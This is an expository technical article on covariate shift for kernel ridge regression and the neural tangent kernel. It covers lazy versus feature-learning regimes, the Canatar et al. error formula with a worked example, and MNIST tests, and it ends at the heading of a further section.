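# Covariate shift under the neural tangent kernel, and whether its predictions hold for trained networks

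## Covariate shift, kernels and wide neural networks

Covariate shift is a change in a machine-learning model's inputs (covariates, in statistics) between training and use, while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. The usual test of a model, its error on held-out examples from the training source, predicts its error in use only if the inputs in use come from that source too. Nobody has a general formula for how much error a given shift adds for neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that training tunes to fit examples. Kernel methods are older, simpler models whose predictions have a closed form. To a good approximation, their error on shifted inputs does too. A 2018 result showed that a wide enough neural network, suitably scaled, trains almost exactly like a kernel method. How well the kernel theory describes the networks people actually train depends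 on the conditions this result requires.

### What shifts and what stays

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. Training pairs come from a density $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ and test pairs from $q(x,y) = q(x)\,q(y\mid x)$. Covariate shift means

$$q(x) \neq p(x), \qquad q(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x).$$

*Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in demographics but whose doctors apply the same diagnostic criteria.

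Label shift reverses the roles of $x$ and $y$, so that $q(y) \neq p(y)$ while $q(x\mid y) = p(x\mid y)$. The example in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) is a disease that becomes more common, while the distribution of symptoms stays the same among infected people and among healthy people. This is not covariate shift, because a patient with given symptoms is now more likely to have the disease, so $q(y\mid x)$ has changed.

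A change in the labelling rule, often called concept shift, alters $p(y\mid x)$ but not $p(x)$. For example, two newspapers in different places could receive the same articles but label different ones as "local news".

Real changes can fall between these categories. For example, *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) deals with labels whose frequency changes by different amounts for different values of some features, as when a disease becomes more common only among older people. Most of the theory below assumes pure covariate shift.

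The density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ measures the shift at each input. A ratio of 5 means that inputs like $x$ are five times as common in use as in training. If $f^*(x)$ is the average label at $x$ and $f$ is the fitted model, the matched error and the shifted error are

$$E_p = \int p(x)\,\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2 dx, \qquad E_q = \int q(x)\,\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2 dx = \int p(x)\,w(x)\,\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2 dx.$$

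The last step requires $p(x) > 0$ wherever $q(x) > 0$. It also suggests importance weighting as a remedy, which multiplies each training example's loss by $w(x)$. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) traces the idea to Shimodaira (2000).

Under squared loss the best possible predictor is $f^*$, and covariate shift does not change $f^*$. A flexible enough model with unlimited data would therefore lose nothing, provided the training inputs covered every region where test inputs fall. Covariate shift can do harm when data is finite or the model is limited, because the learner then fits some regions well and others poorly, and the shift may put more inputs in the regions it fits poorly. Predicting the harm requires knowing where a particular learner's errors are, which can be worked out for kernel methods.

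### Kernel ridge regression and its modes

A kernel $K(x,x')$ is a symmetric function that scores how similar two inputs are. It must also be positive semidefinite, so that no matrix of scores has a negative eigenvalue. Kernel ridge regression looks for the function that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_K^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the ridge and $\|f\|_K$ is a norm attached to the kernel, large for functions that are expensive to build from the kernel's similarity scores. The solution is

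$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^\top (\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)^{-1} \mathbf{y}.$$

Here $\mathbf{K}$ holds the scores between all pairs of training inputs, $k(x)$ holds the scores between $x$ and each training input, and $\mathbf{y}$ holds the labels. With a single training example, the formula reduces to $\hat f(x) = y_1 K(x,x_1)/(K(x_1,x_1)+\lambda)$. The prediction is then the training label scaled by the similarity between $x$ and $x_1$, and it is zero when they have no similarity. As the ridge tends to zero, the predictions at the training inputs approach their labels, provided $\mathbf{K}$ has an inverse.

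To see where errors remain, it helps to change coordinates. The kernel modes $\phi_k$ and their eigenvalues $\eta_k$ solve

$$\int p(x')\,K(x,x')\,\phi_k(x')\,dx' = \eta_k\,\phi_k(x),$$

and the modes are orthonormal under the training distribution: the average of $\phi_j\phi_k$ is one if $j=k$ and zero otherwise. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, with a kernel that depends only on the distance between two points, the modes are sines and cosines, and for typical smooth kernels the slow waves have the large eigenvalues.

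Expand the target as $f^* = \sum_k a_k\phi_k$. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated what kernel ridge regression learns from $n$ examples, averaged over training sets:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat f(x) = \sum_k \frac{n\eta_k}{n\eta_k+\kappa}\,a_k\,\phi_k(x), \qquad \kappa = \lambda + \kappa\sum_k \frac{\eta_k}{n\eta_k+\kappa}.$$

The number $\kappa$ acts as an effective ridge. It exceeds $\lambda$ because the modes that $n$ examples cannot resolve behave like an additional penalty on the rest. On average, a mode is nine-tenths learned when $n\eta_k = 9\kappa$ and one-tenth learned when $n\eta_k = \kappa/9$. Modes with larger eigenvalues therefore need fewer examples to learn.

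The modes depend on both the kernel and the training distribution $p$, so the same kernel has different modes if the training inputs come from only half the circle. The test distribution $q$ does not affect the fitted function. It only changes how much each remaining error counts, and since modes that are orthogonal under $p$ are usually not orthogonal under $q$, errors in different modes can reinforce or cancel one another. The overlap matrix describes these interactions.

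### The neural tangent kernel

We can connect this to neural networks by looking at how a network's outputs, instead of its weights, change during gradient descent, the standard training procedure.

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network with weights $\theta$ and let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$. Gradient descent with very small steps, taking the learning rate as the unit of time, moves the weights by

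$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f(x_i)}\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training set, then changes by

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f(x_i)}, \qquad \Theta_t(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

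The function $\Theta_t$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. When $\Theta_t(x,x_i)$ is large, a step that corrects the output at $x_i$ also changes the output at $x$ substantially. The derivation holds at any width, and its only approximation is that the steps are small. The difficulty is that the gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel starts out random and changes during training, as the subscript $t$ indicates.

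Suppose for the moment that it does not change. With squared loss the equation is linear, and training to the end gives

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y} - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $X$ is the set of training inputs and $f_0$ is the untrained network. Averaged over random initializations, for which $f_0$ has mean zero, this is exactly ridgeless kernel regression with the NTK as the kernel. Stopping early leaves the small-eigenvalue components unfinished, since the error along each component decays exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Adding a penalty $\tfrac12\beta\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the initial weights turns the solution into kernel regression with a ridge of $\beta$.

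In this formula, the random starting function $f_0$ cancels out at the training inputs, but a single trained network keeps most of its initial random value at test inputs that are only weakly similar to the training data.

### Why the kernel can stay fixed, and why it need not

A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units is enough to see the mechanism. Take

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

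with $a_j$ and the entries of $w_j$ starting as independent random numbers of order one and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. Its NTK is

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac1m\sum_j \sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x') \;+\; (x\cdot x')\,\frac1m\sum_j a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x').$$

At initialization the kernel is an average over $m$ independent units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed, computable function as $m$ grows. During training, the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight has a factor of $1/\sqrt m$, so each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt m$. This changes each unit's contribution to the output by about $1/m$. When the changes from all $m$ units are in the same direction, they add up to a change of order one, which is enough to fit the data. The terms inside the kernel's averages each change by only about $1/\sqrt m$, and so does the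 kernel.

Jacot and colleagues proved the limiting statement for fully connected networks of any depth. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) gave a convergence rate in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. With squared loss, a fixed training set and a learning rate below a threshold set by the kernel's eigenvalues, the trained network stays within order $1/\sqrt m$ of its linearization. The linearization is the network's first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around initialization. This kind of training is called the kernel regime or lazy training.

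It would be easy to conclude that width causes laziness. That is not quite right, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, pointed out: the cause is the scale of the output. Almost any differentiable model becomes lazy if its initial output is zero and one multiplies its output by a large enough constant, because tiny weight changes then suffice to fit the labels. For squared loss their criterion is

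$$\|f_0 - y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f\|}{\|Df\|^2} \ll 1,$$

that is, the distance the outputs must travel, times the curvature of the model in its weights, should be small compared with the square of its slope. For a two-layer network with prefactor $\alpha(m)$ in place of $1/\sqrt m$, they bounded the average of this quantity by a constant times $m^{-1/2} + 1/(m\,\alpha(m))$. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt m$ both terms vanish as the network widens. With $\alpha = 1/m$ the second one never does.

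With the prefactor $1/m$, the learning rate must rise in proportion to $m$ for the outputs to learn at a finite speed. By the same arithmetic as before, each weight then moves by an amount of order one, however wide the network is. The hidden units change what they respond to, so the kernel changes too. This is called feature learning, or the rich regime. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) treats it as a second infinite-width limit, the mean-field limit, alongside the NTK. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) works out the deep case. If the output is given an extra factor $m^{-d}$ and the learning rate is adjusted to match, $d=0$ is the NTK limit, any $d<1/2$ still yields no feature learning as width grows, and at $d=1/2$ the features in every layer evolve at a finite rate. With one further condition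 on the learning rate, $d=1/2$ gives the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which practitioners use to keep feature learning intact as they scale models up. A very wide modern network therefore need not be near the kernel regime, and Halverson writes that the frozen kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

### The random-feature kernel is only half of the NTK

The one-hidden-layer kernel above is a sum of two averages. The average of $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')$ comes from training the output weights $a_j$, and the average containing $\sigma'$ comes from training the hidden weights $w_j$. If the hidden weights stay frozen at their random values and only the output layer is trained, the $\sigma'$ average disappears. The remaining average is the random-feature kernel, and the model is called a random-feature model.

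Deeper networks have the same structure. In Jacot and colleagues' recursion, each added layer contributes a new last-layer term and multiplies the old NTK by a factor built from $\sigma'$, which carries the learning done in the layers below. (The words "random features" also have a looser use. Both Lee and colleagues and Chizat and colleagues apply them to the linearized network, whose features are gradients at random weights.)

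The distinction matters because much of the theory of covariate shift concerns random-feature models, where the number of trained weights equals the width and the mathematics is simpler. The same formulas apply to the NTK, since both kernels are fixed, but the numerical results do not carry over. The two kernels have different modes and eigenvalues, so a shift that is harmless for one may increase the error of the other.

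A more basic limit is that a random-feature model is linear in the weights it trains, so it equals its linearization at every width. A theorem about such a model can therefore be correct without showing whether a network that trains all its layers behaves like a kernel method.

### From kernels to networks in three premises

To use a kernel calculation as a prediction about a trained network's shifted error, one needs three things to be true:

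1. The trained network stays close to its linearization.
2. The closeness holds at the shifted test inputs, as well as near the training data.
3. The shifted error of the kernel model can be calculated.

The way they combine is just the triangle inequality. If $f_{\text{net}}$ is the trained network and $f_{\text{lin}}$ its linearization, then

$$\left|\sqrt{E_q(f_{\text{net}})} - \sqrt{E_q(f_{\text{lin}})}\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\int q(x)\,\big(f_{\text{net}}(x)-f_{\text{lin}}(x)\big)^2 dx}.$$

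Premises 1 and 2 keep the right-hand side small, and premise 3 gives $E_q(f_{\text{lin}})$. If the right-hand side is large, the network may do much worse or much better under the shift than the kernel formula predicts. So if a premise fails, we can no longer rely on the prediction, but the failure doesn't imply that the network will do badly.

The kernel predictions assume that the trained network stays close to its linearization. A scaling that permits feature learning breaks this premise at any width. A learning rate above the threshold can also break it, as can a training set too large for the width, because the theorems hold the data fixed while the width grows. The loss function matters too, and the theory on this point has changed recently. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability. If each label puts probability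 one on a single class, this loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the raw outputs, called logits, grow without limit.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that this makes the kernel approximation fail if training continues forever. In fully connected and residual networks of any finite width, the kernel on the training inputs eventually moves away from the infinite-width NTK, by a distance that does not shrink as the width increases. Their proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed near its limit, its smallest eigenvalue on the training inputs would stay above some positive constant. Training would then drive the weights to infinity, which is incompatible with the kernel staying near its limit. The result depends on the order of the limits. If the training time is fixed as the width grows, Jacot and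 colleagues' theorem still applies, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each output is bounded.

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, identified two conditions that each restore the kernel regime for unlimited training time. The first is a penalty on the distance between the weights and their initial values. The second is label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability, so that the optimal logits are finite. Under either condition, a network of width $m$ stays within order $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$ of its linearization, where the constant $c$ depends on the architecture. With label smoothing alone, this bound applies to the differences between logits, which determine the predicted probabilities. Ordinary weight decay does not meet the first condition, because it pulls weights towards zero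 rather than towards their initial values. Under label smoothing, the theorem can require a large width.

Existing theorems guarantee that a wide trained network stays close to its kernel approximation beyond the training points, but only within a region fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues' guarantee covers inputs of norm at most one. Plenk and colleagues' guarantee holds uniformly over a bounded, closed set of inputs, with a constant that depends on the set. If a shift only moves probability around inside the region, the guarantee still applies to a wide enough network, even where the density ratio is very large. These theorems don't cover inputs that fall outside the region after a shift.

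A one-hidden-layer example with scalar inputs from Plenk and colleagues shows why. The second derivative of the output with respect to the hidden weights controls the error of a first-order expansion, and its bound grows like $x^2/\sqrt m$, up to a logarithmic factor. Going from $x=1$ to $x=10$ loosens the bound a hundredfold, and offsetting that takes ten thousand times the width. The slope of the output in the weights can also grow like $x$, in which case the bound loosens only tenfold relative to the size of the learned change, and a hundredfold increase in width offsets it. These are upper bounds, so the true error may be smaller, but they give no single finite width that guarantees a small error for all inputs.

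In practice, a researcher may know only that the network and its linearization agree on average over held-out inputs from the training distribution, which is a weaker guarantee. The mean squared gap between them under the test distribution is at most the mean squared gap under the training distribution times the largest ratio of test density to training density. The two can therefore agree closely on average under the training distribution but disagree widely in a region where training inputs are rare. If the density ratio is unbounded, average agreement under the training distribution places no limit on the mean squared gap under the test distribution.

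Canatar and colleagues derived a formula for the error of kernel ridge regression under covariate shift, for any kernel. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and treated the model's output at a random training input as a Gaussian variable. In principle the formula holds in a limit of many training examples, but it can fail where the Gaussian approximation is poor. Using it requires the modes, their eigenvalues, the overlap matrix and the coefficients of the target function, which are not always available. For a network of finite width, the relevant kernel is the empirical NTK at initialization, and its modes are not exactly those of the infinite-width limit.

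Two other limitations matter more in practice. First, the formula assumes squared loss, so it does not cover every classifier that satisfies Plenk and colleagues' conditions, even though such a classifier has a well-defined kernel description. Second, the expansion $f^* = \sum_k a_k\phi_k$ determines the target only where the training distribution has some probability. If test inputs fall outside that region, two targets with identical coefficients can differ there by any amount, and the shifted error then depends on properties of the target that cannot be determined from the training distribution.

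## The test error of a kernel model on shifted inputs

Kernel ridge regression leaves the modes with small eigenvalues mostly unlearned, so its error on shifted inputs depends on how large those modes are there. Canatar and colleagues give a formula for this error that depends on the test distribution only through one matrix.

### The formula

Suppose that $n$ training inputs come from $p$, and that each label equals $f^*(x_i)$ plus independent noise with variance $\varepsilon^2$. The test distribution $q$ enters through the overlap matrix,

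$$\mathcal O_{jk} = \int q(x)\,\phi_j(x)\,\phi_k(x)\,dx .$$

A diagonal entry $\mathcal O_{kk}$ is the mean square of mode $k$ on the test inputs, which equals 1 when there is no shift. An off-diagonal entry is the average product of two different modes, which is zero when there is no shift. One can estimate the matrix without test labels by averaging products of modes over a sample of test inputs.

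In the notation used so far, the shifted error averaged over training sets is

$$E_q = E_p + \frac{\gamma'-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon^2 + \kappa^2\,\mathbf a^\top (n\Lambda+\kappa I)^{-1}\,\mathcal O'\,(n\Lambda+\kappa I)^{-1}\mathbf a, \qquad \mathcal O' = \mathcal O - \frac{1-\gamma'}{1-\gamma}\,I,$$

where the matched error is

$$E_p = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf a^\top (n\Lambda+\kappa I)^{-2}\,\mathbf a .$$

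Here $\mathbf a$ is the vector of target coefficients $a_k$, $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues $\eta_k$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The effective ridge $\kappa$ solves the same equation as before, $\kappa = \lambda + \kappa\sum_k \eta_k/(n\eta_k+\kappa)$. The remaining two symbols are

$$\gamma = \frac1n\sum_k\left(\frac{n\eta_k}{n\eta_k+\kappa}\right)^2, \qquad \gamma' = \frac1n\sum_k \mathcal O_{kk}\left(\frac{n\eta_k}{n\eta_k+\kappa}\right)^2 .$$

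The fraction in brackets is the share of mode $k$ that the model learns on average. A fully learned mode adds 1 to the sum and an unlearned one adds 0, so $\gamma$ is roughly the number of learned modes per training example. In $\gamma'$, each mode is weighted by its mean square on the test inputs.

(The ridge $\lambda$ follows the convention of the previous section. The opening equation of the paper puts a factor of one half on the squared errors alone, but its derivation uses the convention here.)

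The formula is easier to read after a change of variables. Let

$$b_k = \frac{\kappa\,a_k}{n\eta_k+\kappa}$$

be the part of the coefficient $a_k$ that the average fit leaves unlearned. The matched error becomes $E_p = (\|b\|^2+\gamma\varepsilon^2)/(1-\gamma)$, and the last term of the formula becomes $b^\top\mathcal O' b$. Collecting the multiples of $\|b\|^2$ gives $\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\gamma'}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\gamma'}{1-\gamma}$, and the multiples of $\varepsilon^2$ add up to the same factor. So

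$$E_q = b^\top \mathcal O\, b + \frac{\gamma'}{1-\gamma}\left(\|b\|^2+\varepsilon^2\right).$$

The supplement to the paper splits the same expression into bias and variance. The bias $b^\top\mathcal O b$ is the error that would remain if one averaged the fitted functions from many training sets. The variance is the scatter of individual fits around that average.

It may seem odd that $\|b\|^2$ appears next to the label noise. The reason is that the unlearned part of the target acts like noise: it pushes the labels up at some training inputs and down at others, and the fit wrongly attributes some of this to the modes it can learn. Since $E_p+\varepsilon^2 = (\|b\|^2+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\gamma)$, one can also write

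$$E_q = b^\top\mathcal O\, b + \gamma'\left(E_p+\varepsilon^2\right).$$

The measured error on held-out examples from the training source is $E_p+\varepsilon^2$, because their labels are noisy too. The variance under the shift is $\gamma'$ times this measured error. The bias is harder to estimate because it depends on the target's coefficients in the modes that the model has not learned.

### The replica method, and what others have proved

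The calculation begins by assigning every candidate function a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta H}$, where $H$ is the penalized training loss up to a constant factor. As $\beta$ grows, all the probability collapses onto the fitted function. Derivatives of $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that normalizes these probabilities, then give the mean and covariance of the fit, and with them the error. The obstacle is that nobody can directly average $\log Z$ over training sets. The replica method gets round this with the identity

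$$\mathbb E\log Z = \lim_{r\to0}\frac{\mathbb E Z^r-1}{r}.$$

For a whole number $r$, $Z^r$ describes $r$ copies, or replicas, of the model that share one training set. Its average is then tractable, so one calculates the average for whole $r$ and uses the resulting expression near $r=0$.

This last step is not rigorous, because a function's values at whole numbers do not in general determine its values near zero. Canatar and colleagues also take the limit of many examples before the limit $r\to0$, without proving that the order makes no difference. Their Gaussian approximation relies on the model's error being a sum of many uncorrelated terms, but uncorrelated terms need not be independent. They also assume that all the replicas are statistically interchangeable, which is probably the least worrying assumption because the training loss is convex and has a single minimum.

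Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) later reached much of the same formula without replicas. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, they proved a result for ridge regression with many input features that matches the expression above term by term. Their theorem lets the number of features and the number of examples grow in proportion, and it requires the features to be linear combinations of independent variables, with variances that neither shrink to zero nor grow without bound. Kernel modes generally break this requirement. On a circle, for instance, the modes $\sqrt2\sin x$ and $\sqrt2\cos x$ are uncorrelated but not independent, because their squares always add up to 2.

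In *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) proved the matched-error formula for kernels, with explicit error bounds at finite $n$. Their conditions concern the kernel's eigenvalues and how strongly its modes fluctuate, and they checked them for kernels on a high-dimensional sphere that depend only on the inner product of two inputs. Neither of these two theorems covers a nonlinear kernel under covariate shift, the case of most interest here.

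Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, rederived the earlier replica results from random matrix theory, and their derivation gives the clearest account of $\kappa$. A finite training set gives a distorted estimate of the features' covariance. In a large problem, one can replace this estimate with the true covariance if one also raises the ridge from $\lambda$ to an effective ridge $\kappa$, which accounts for the randomness of the sample.

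The formula fails in some cases. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, studied inputs on a line with the label $+1$ to the right of zero and $-1$ to the left, where training inputs become scarce near zero. With a vanishing ridge and a very wide kernel, the fit is a straight line between the two training points closest to zero, one on each side. Almost all the error comes from the gap between them, so it depends on the random positions of these two points, and this randomness does not average out with more data. When the density of inputs falls linearly to zero at the boundary, the true error shrinks like $n^{-1}$, while the spectral theory predicts $n^{-4/3}$.

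A large enough ridge makes the prediction correct again. The required ridge scales as $n^{-1/(d+\chi)}$ in $d$ dimensions, where the density near the boundary grows as the distance from it to the power $\chi$. Without a ridge, the predicted rate becomes correct only as the dimension grows. These results assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. A shift that moves test inputs towards such a boundary would presumably increase the dependence on a few training points. Tomasini and colleagues also point out that real images violate the theory's assumptions, and that its success on them is not well understood.

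### A worked example

Consider linear regression with 100 independent Gaussian input coordinates and the kernel $K(x,x') = x\cdot x'/100$. Each mode is one coordinate divided by its standard deviation, and its eigenvalue is the coordinate's variance divided by 100. Twenty coordinates have variance 4, which gives 20 strong modes with eigenvalue 0.04. The other 80 have variance 0.25, which gives 80 weak modes with eigenvalue 0.0025. The target power, or sum of squared target coefficients, is 0.8 in the strong modes and 0.2 in the weak modes. There are 100 training examples, no label noise, and a ridge of 0.68.

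The effective ridge is 1, which one can check by substitution:

$$0.68 + \frac{20\times0.04}{4+1} + \frac{80\times0.0025}{0.25+1} = 0.68+0.16+0.16 = 1 .$$

On average the model learns $4/5$ of each strong mode and $0.25/1.25 = 1/5$ of each weak one. The unlearned power is $0.8\times0.2^2 = 0.032$ in the strong modes and $0.2\times0.8^2 = 0.128$ in the weak modes, so $\|b\|^2 = 0.16$. The weak modes account for four-fifths of this unlearned power, though they carry only a fifth of the target's power. By coincidence, $\gamma = (20\times0.8^2+80\times0.2^2)/100$ is also 0.16. The matched error is therefore $0.16/0.84 = 0.190$.

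In this model, a diagonal overlap is the ratio of a coordinate's test variance to its training variance. Shift A halves the test variance of the strong coordinates and doubles that of the weak ones. Shift B does the reverse.

| | No shift | Shift A: overlaps 0.5 (strong), 2 (weak) | Shift B: overlaps 2 (strong), 0.5 (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.160 | 0.272 | 0.128 |
| Variance | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.052 |
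| Error | 0.190 | 0.296 | 0.180 |
| Target's variance on the test inputs | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Error as a share of that variance | 19% | 37% | 11% |
| Error if trained on the test distribution | 0.190 | 0.285 | 0.115 |

The two shifts differ more when the model's error is measured relative to the target's variance on the test inputs, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero. Without a shift, the model's error is 19% of this variance. Under shift A the variance falls to 0.8 and the error rises, so the ratio rises to 37%. Under shift B the variance rises to 1.7 and the error falls by only 0.01, so the ratio falls to 11%.

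The last row gives the error of a model trained on the test distribution, with the same 100 examples and the same ridge. Because the overlap matrix is diagonal, we can redo the calculation for this model by multiplying each eigenvalue and each squared coefficient by its overlap. Under shift A, its error would be 0.285. Nearly all of the original model's rise from 0.190 to 0.296 therefore comes from a harder test problem, and only about 0.01 comes from the mismatch between training and test inputs. Shift B lowered the original model's error to 0.180, but training on the test distribution would have lowered it further, to 0.115, which is a larger improvement than under shift A.

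A drop in accuracy after deployment does not measure how much one could gain by collecting data from the new source, though people often confuse the two. The gain could be large even if accuracy has not changed.

### Why a shift can help

When the training distribution is fixed, a shift lowers the test error if it moves the test inputs to where the fit was already good. In shift B, the test inputs vary more along well-learned directions and less along badly learned ones. Variance rises because the fit still has some scatter along the well-learned directions, but bias falls by more, so the error falls.

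With enough label noise, shift B increases the error instead of reducing it. Noise adds $\varepsilon^2\gamma'/(1-\gamma)$ to the error, and this term is $0.19\,\varepsilon^2$ with no shift and $0.32\,\varepsilon^2$ under shift B. The reversal happens when the noise variance exceeds 0.08.

The off-diagonal overlaps also affect the bias. Suppose two modes have unlearned parts 0.3 and −0.3, and the test distribution gives them an overlap of 0.5 while leaving both diagonal entries at 1. The bias falls from 0.18 to 0.09, because the two errors tend to cancel on the test inputs. If both unlearned parts were 0.3, the same overlap would raise the bias to 0.27. The overlap matrix alone therefore doesn't determine whether a shift will help.

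The best ridge can also change with the test distribution. Patil and colleagues proved that it is the same for every test covariance in the special case where the target's weights are random and equally spread over all directions, so one can then tune it on data from the training source. But in an experiment on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, they removed some digits from the test set, and the best ridge fell from 1.03 with all the digits present to 0.48 without the 4s, 0 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. The best ridge can be negative because the effective ridge includes a contribution from the finite sample, and a negative $\lambda$ cancels some of it.

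More surprisingly, a mismatch can help when the test distribution is fixed and one chooses the training distribution. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015) argued in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* that this can happen whatever the target function is. González's thesis, *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (2015), calls the best training distribution for a given test distribution its dual distribution.

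Test error can be lower when the training proportions differ from the test proportions. Suppose 90% of test inputs belong to one group and 10% to another, that nothing learned about one group helps with the other, and that the error in each group is one divided by its number of training examples. With 100 training examples split 90 to 10, the average test error is $0.9/90+0.1/10 = 0.020$. With a split of 75 to 25, it is $0.9/75+0.1/25 = 0.016$. The second split does better because the common group already has many examples, so adding one to the rare group reduces the average error more. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that mismatched proportions help in many mixtures of this kind, and in some sense generically, even with no transfer between the components.

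In regression, the gain can come from inputs that vary more along directions that are hard to learn. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) describes a case in which $n$ examples from a shifted distribution are more informative about the target than $n$ examples from the test distribution. The shifted distribution puts more weight on high-frequency directions, so the error falls as a faster power of $n$.

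The opposite strategy can work when data is scarce. Canatar and colleagues considered a linear target that depends on 60 of 120 input directions, with nearly all its power in 40 of them. With fewer than 60 examples, training inputs that varied along only those 40 directions gave a lower test error than inputs that varied along all 60, because the model had fewer coefficients to fit and the omitted ones were small. The advantage disappears with more data, because the model cannot learn the target's dependence on the other 20 directions from inputs that don't vary along them.

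When the learning method is fixed, a mismatched training distribution may help only by making up for a poor choice of method. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) raises this objection and tests it for Boolean functions, which map strings of zeros and ones to a zero or a one, by letting an efficient learner adapt optimally to each training distribution. Some classes of functions are still learnable under some training distribution but not under the test distribution itself, so the objection does not hold in general. It does apply to gains calculated from the kernel formula, which holds the kernel and the ridge fixed, because a better kernel might achieve the same gain with matched data.

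### Tests on handwritten digits

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 MNIST images of 8s and 9s, labeled $-1$ and $1$. They treated these images as the whole input space, so a distribution over inputs is a list of 1,000 probabilities, there are at most 1,000 modes, and diagonalizing a matrix gives every quantity in the formula. The kernel was the NTK of a fully connected network of depth 3 with ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They compared the formula with regression using this kernel and with trained networks with 2,000 hidden units per layer.

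For the first test, they kept the training distribution uniform and changed the test distribution. The formula is differentiable in the test probabilities, so they used gradient descent on the predicted error to find a helpful test distribution and gradient ascent to find a harmful one. Images with high probability in one had low probability in the other. Over 35 random trials, the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves for both the kernel and the networks. Compared with the error when both distributions were uniform, the error was lower on the helpful test distribution and higher on the harmful one.

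For a fixed training distribution, the shifted error is an average of the expected errors at the individual images, so the test distribution that helps most puts all its probability on the image with the smallest expected error. The optimized distributions concentrated on a single image as the descent ran longer. Helpful shifts of this kind exist for any model that makes larger errors on some inputs than on others, but the experiment shows that the formula correctly predicts the size of the change.

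Optimizing the training distribution is harder, because every change to it also changes the modes, the eigenvalues and the effective ridge. With the test distribution uniform over the 1,000 images, minimizing the predicted error for a training set of 30 samples put most of the probability on about 30 images. These looked like typical 8s and 9s and were close to the centre of their class, as measured by the kernel. With 30 samples, drawing from this distribution gave a lower test error than uniform sampling, both in kernel regression and in the networks of width 2,000.

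The benefit was specific to the sample budget. With more than 30 samples, the same distribution could do worse than uniform sampling because it kept drawing images already in the training set. Distributions optimized for larger budgets were flatter. At a budget of 10, the procedure selected the simplest examples, while at 1,000 there was no visible difference between images with high and low probability.

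One drawback of choosing training data this way is that the calculation uses the labels of all 1,000 images to decide which 30 to train on. It also needs the test distribution, as Canatar and colleagues acknowledge, and a decomposition of the kernel that takes a lot of computation for large datasets. The tests also cover only fairly mild shifts. Training and test inputs come from the same 1,000 images, and when the training distribution is uniform, no density ratio can exceed 1,000. Inputs with no training density need separate treatment, which comes later.

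The agreement for neural networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the set-up suppresses feature learning. The networks were wide, had at most 1,000 distinct images to fit, and started from the NTK initialization, the scaling that makes a wide network train like its kernel. The paper states that for neural networks "our theory's applicability is limited to their kernel regime". The experiment would have revealed an error in the formula or a width too small for the kernel approximation, but it cannot show how well the formula would do when features change.

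If the hidden layers changed substantially during training, the final kernel would have different modes and eigenvalues, and the same pair of distributions would have a different overlap matrix. We could not simply substitute the final kernel into the formula, because it depends on the particular training inputs and labels, whereas the derivation averages over training sets with the kernel held fixed.

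## Which shifts hurt, and whether width protects

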